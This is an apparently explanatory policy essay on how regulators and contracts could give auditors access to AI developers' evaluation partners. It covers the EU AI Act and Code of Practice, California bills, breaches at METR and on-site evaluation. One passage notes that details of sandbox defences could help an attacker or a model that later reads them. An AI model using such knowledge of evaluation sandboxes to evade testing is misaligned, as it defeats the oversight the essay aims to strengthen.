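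The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model and enough information, time and computing power. Under these terms, a company like Irregular could be the external evaluator, and its results would count as the independent check even if nobody had checked its network.

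Europe's Digital Services Act goes further. It requires audits of the largest online platforms and gives auditors comprehensive access to source code and relevant data, as Tlaie and Farrell (2025) note in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. Article 37 also mentions access to the platform's premises. A platform's auditor therefore has a legal right to enter the premises, which an auditor of an AI model lacks.

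California's legislature has advanced SB 813, a framework for independent verification organisations that would assess AI developers, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Approving or registering auditors may improve their quality, but a company can still turn away an approved auditor unless the law also creates a right of access. An infrastructure auditor would benefit most from a clause, in these bills or in Illinois's SB 315, that covers systems run by the developer's contractors.

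Governments can also obtain evidence through investigations. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called a "loss of control", ITPro reports, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the AI industry. Courts can order the parties to a lawsuit to produce records and can usually subpoena outside companies. The commission can also demand documents from companies that are not its main target. These powers could reach an American evaluation partner, though one based abroad would be harder to compel. The process is also slow and usually starts only after something has gone wrong.

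| Contract, pledge or law | Can the auditor examine the infrastructure? | Does it reach an evaluation partner? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's practices for partners, August 2026 | No, the partner checks its own sandbox | Yes, but the partner answers to Anthropic | No stated penalty, though Anthropic can withhold its models |
| Run records and notices proposed in SC Media | Only through records | Yes, if the client's contract includes them | The client could claim a breach of contract |
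| METR's proposals, October 2026 | Ideally, as an employee could | They concern the developer's systems | METR would disclose the limits on its access |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR, October 2026 | Much of Anthropic's own, with stated exclusions | Only as far as Anthropic's own rights extend | METR can report limits and dispute redactions in public |
| Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, November 2026 | Selected internal evaluations and transcripts, with more on request | It covers work inside OpenAI | Transluce publishes the refusal and can appeal to a board committee |
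| White House accord, September 2026 | The pledge is to work with an auditor or evaluator | The developers made the pledge | No legal penalty |
| Article 92 of the EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission can request access to the model and source code | The duty falls on the model's provider | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Evaluators get access to the model and related information | It treats the partner as an evaluator | Depends on how the Commission judges compliance with the Act |

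### Leaks and attacks on evaluators

Developers fear that staff of an evaluation organisation will take secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, measures under discussion include having employees watch embedded evaluators as they work and preventing an evaluator from working at two developers at once. The fear is reasonable, because an outsider may need information that a company regards as a trade secret in order to judge a risk.

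Trade secrecy is a less persuasive reason to hide a test network, because firewall rules reveal little about how to train a model and an auditor can often check them without seeing the tasks. But the evaluation partner also has secrets. If its tasks leak, developers can train models on them, and future scores become meaningless. A description of the sandbox's defences could also help an attacker, or a model that later reads it.

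Evaluators are also targets for attackers because they hold keys to unreleased models and models without safeguards. In a post of 31 August, METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems. In one, a researcher ran an application on a personal cloud machine in March, and a flaw silently disabled the login. An attacker stole a key to a developer's public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR did not notice sooner partly because its ordinary evaluations also use huge numbers of tokens, and the key had no spending limit.

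In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses, using AI agents to automate much of the work. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but somebody had included some sensitive model data by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers took no sensitive information in either case.

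The database mistake resembles the fault at Irregular in that each organisation was wrong about its own system. METR had taken security seriously before the mistake. In February, METR (2026) wrote that it arranged security tests and audits at least once a year. It also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers security controls at a single date. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

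The risk of a serious breach grows with the number of organisations that hold the same material. For example, if ten evaluators each keep a copy of sensitive files and each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), assuming the breaches are independent.

### Secured access on the developer's premises

Much of this danger disappears if the files stay where they are. GovAI argues that embedded assessment can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls than remote testing. Tlaie and Farrell describe a technical version, in which an evaluator can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters. In 2025 they considered on-site evaluation the preferred format but not yet feasible. By mid-October 2026 a METR team had office space at Anthropic, and in November OpenAI agreed to provide Transluce with devices and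 workspace.

On-site work gives the developer more control over the audit. An evaluator on a company laptop has to assume that the company can see every search, and an employee may say less when a colleague is escorting the evaluator. Transluce can use some of its own tools at OpenAI, so it depends less on the company's software. On-site work also protects only the developer's secrets. Working in OpenAI's offices does not help an auditor inspect the machines of a testing company in another country.

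An auditor can check a partner's network with little access. The partner could run a connection test written by the auditor while the auditor watches over a video link, and keep its tasks and network diagram private. An auditor who needs more could visit for a day and leave with only the test results. Both options depend on the partner being truthful about which machines it shows, but they would have been enough to find an honest mistake like the one in 2026.

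### The cost of access and the shortage of evaluators

Deep access also requires skilled staff, who are hard to find. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation cannot hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A legal right to inspect every evaluation partner would be of little use without people to carry out the inspections. The shortage may affect infrastructure checks less than studies of a model's behaviour, because many network engineers could test a firewall without knowing anything about AI alignment.

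Tlaie and Farrell answer the objection that the necessary auditing profession does not yet exist. They argue that early decisions will shape the industry's habits and that poor practices will be harder to change later. They suggest starting with the most advanced models and the highest-stakes uses. For evaluation partners, this could mean starting with tests of unreleased models that run without cyber safeguards, where a mistake in the network can do the most harm.

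Some protections against leaks, such as limiting each evaluator to one developer at a time, would worsen the shortage of specialists because the same number could cover fewer companies. That limit would also hide shared faults, because no evaluator could compare several developers' records and notice that they used the same evaluation partner. A regulator could make that comparison instead if the law let it collect the names of each developer's partners.
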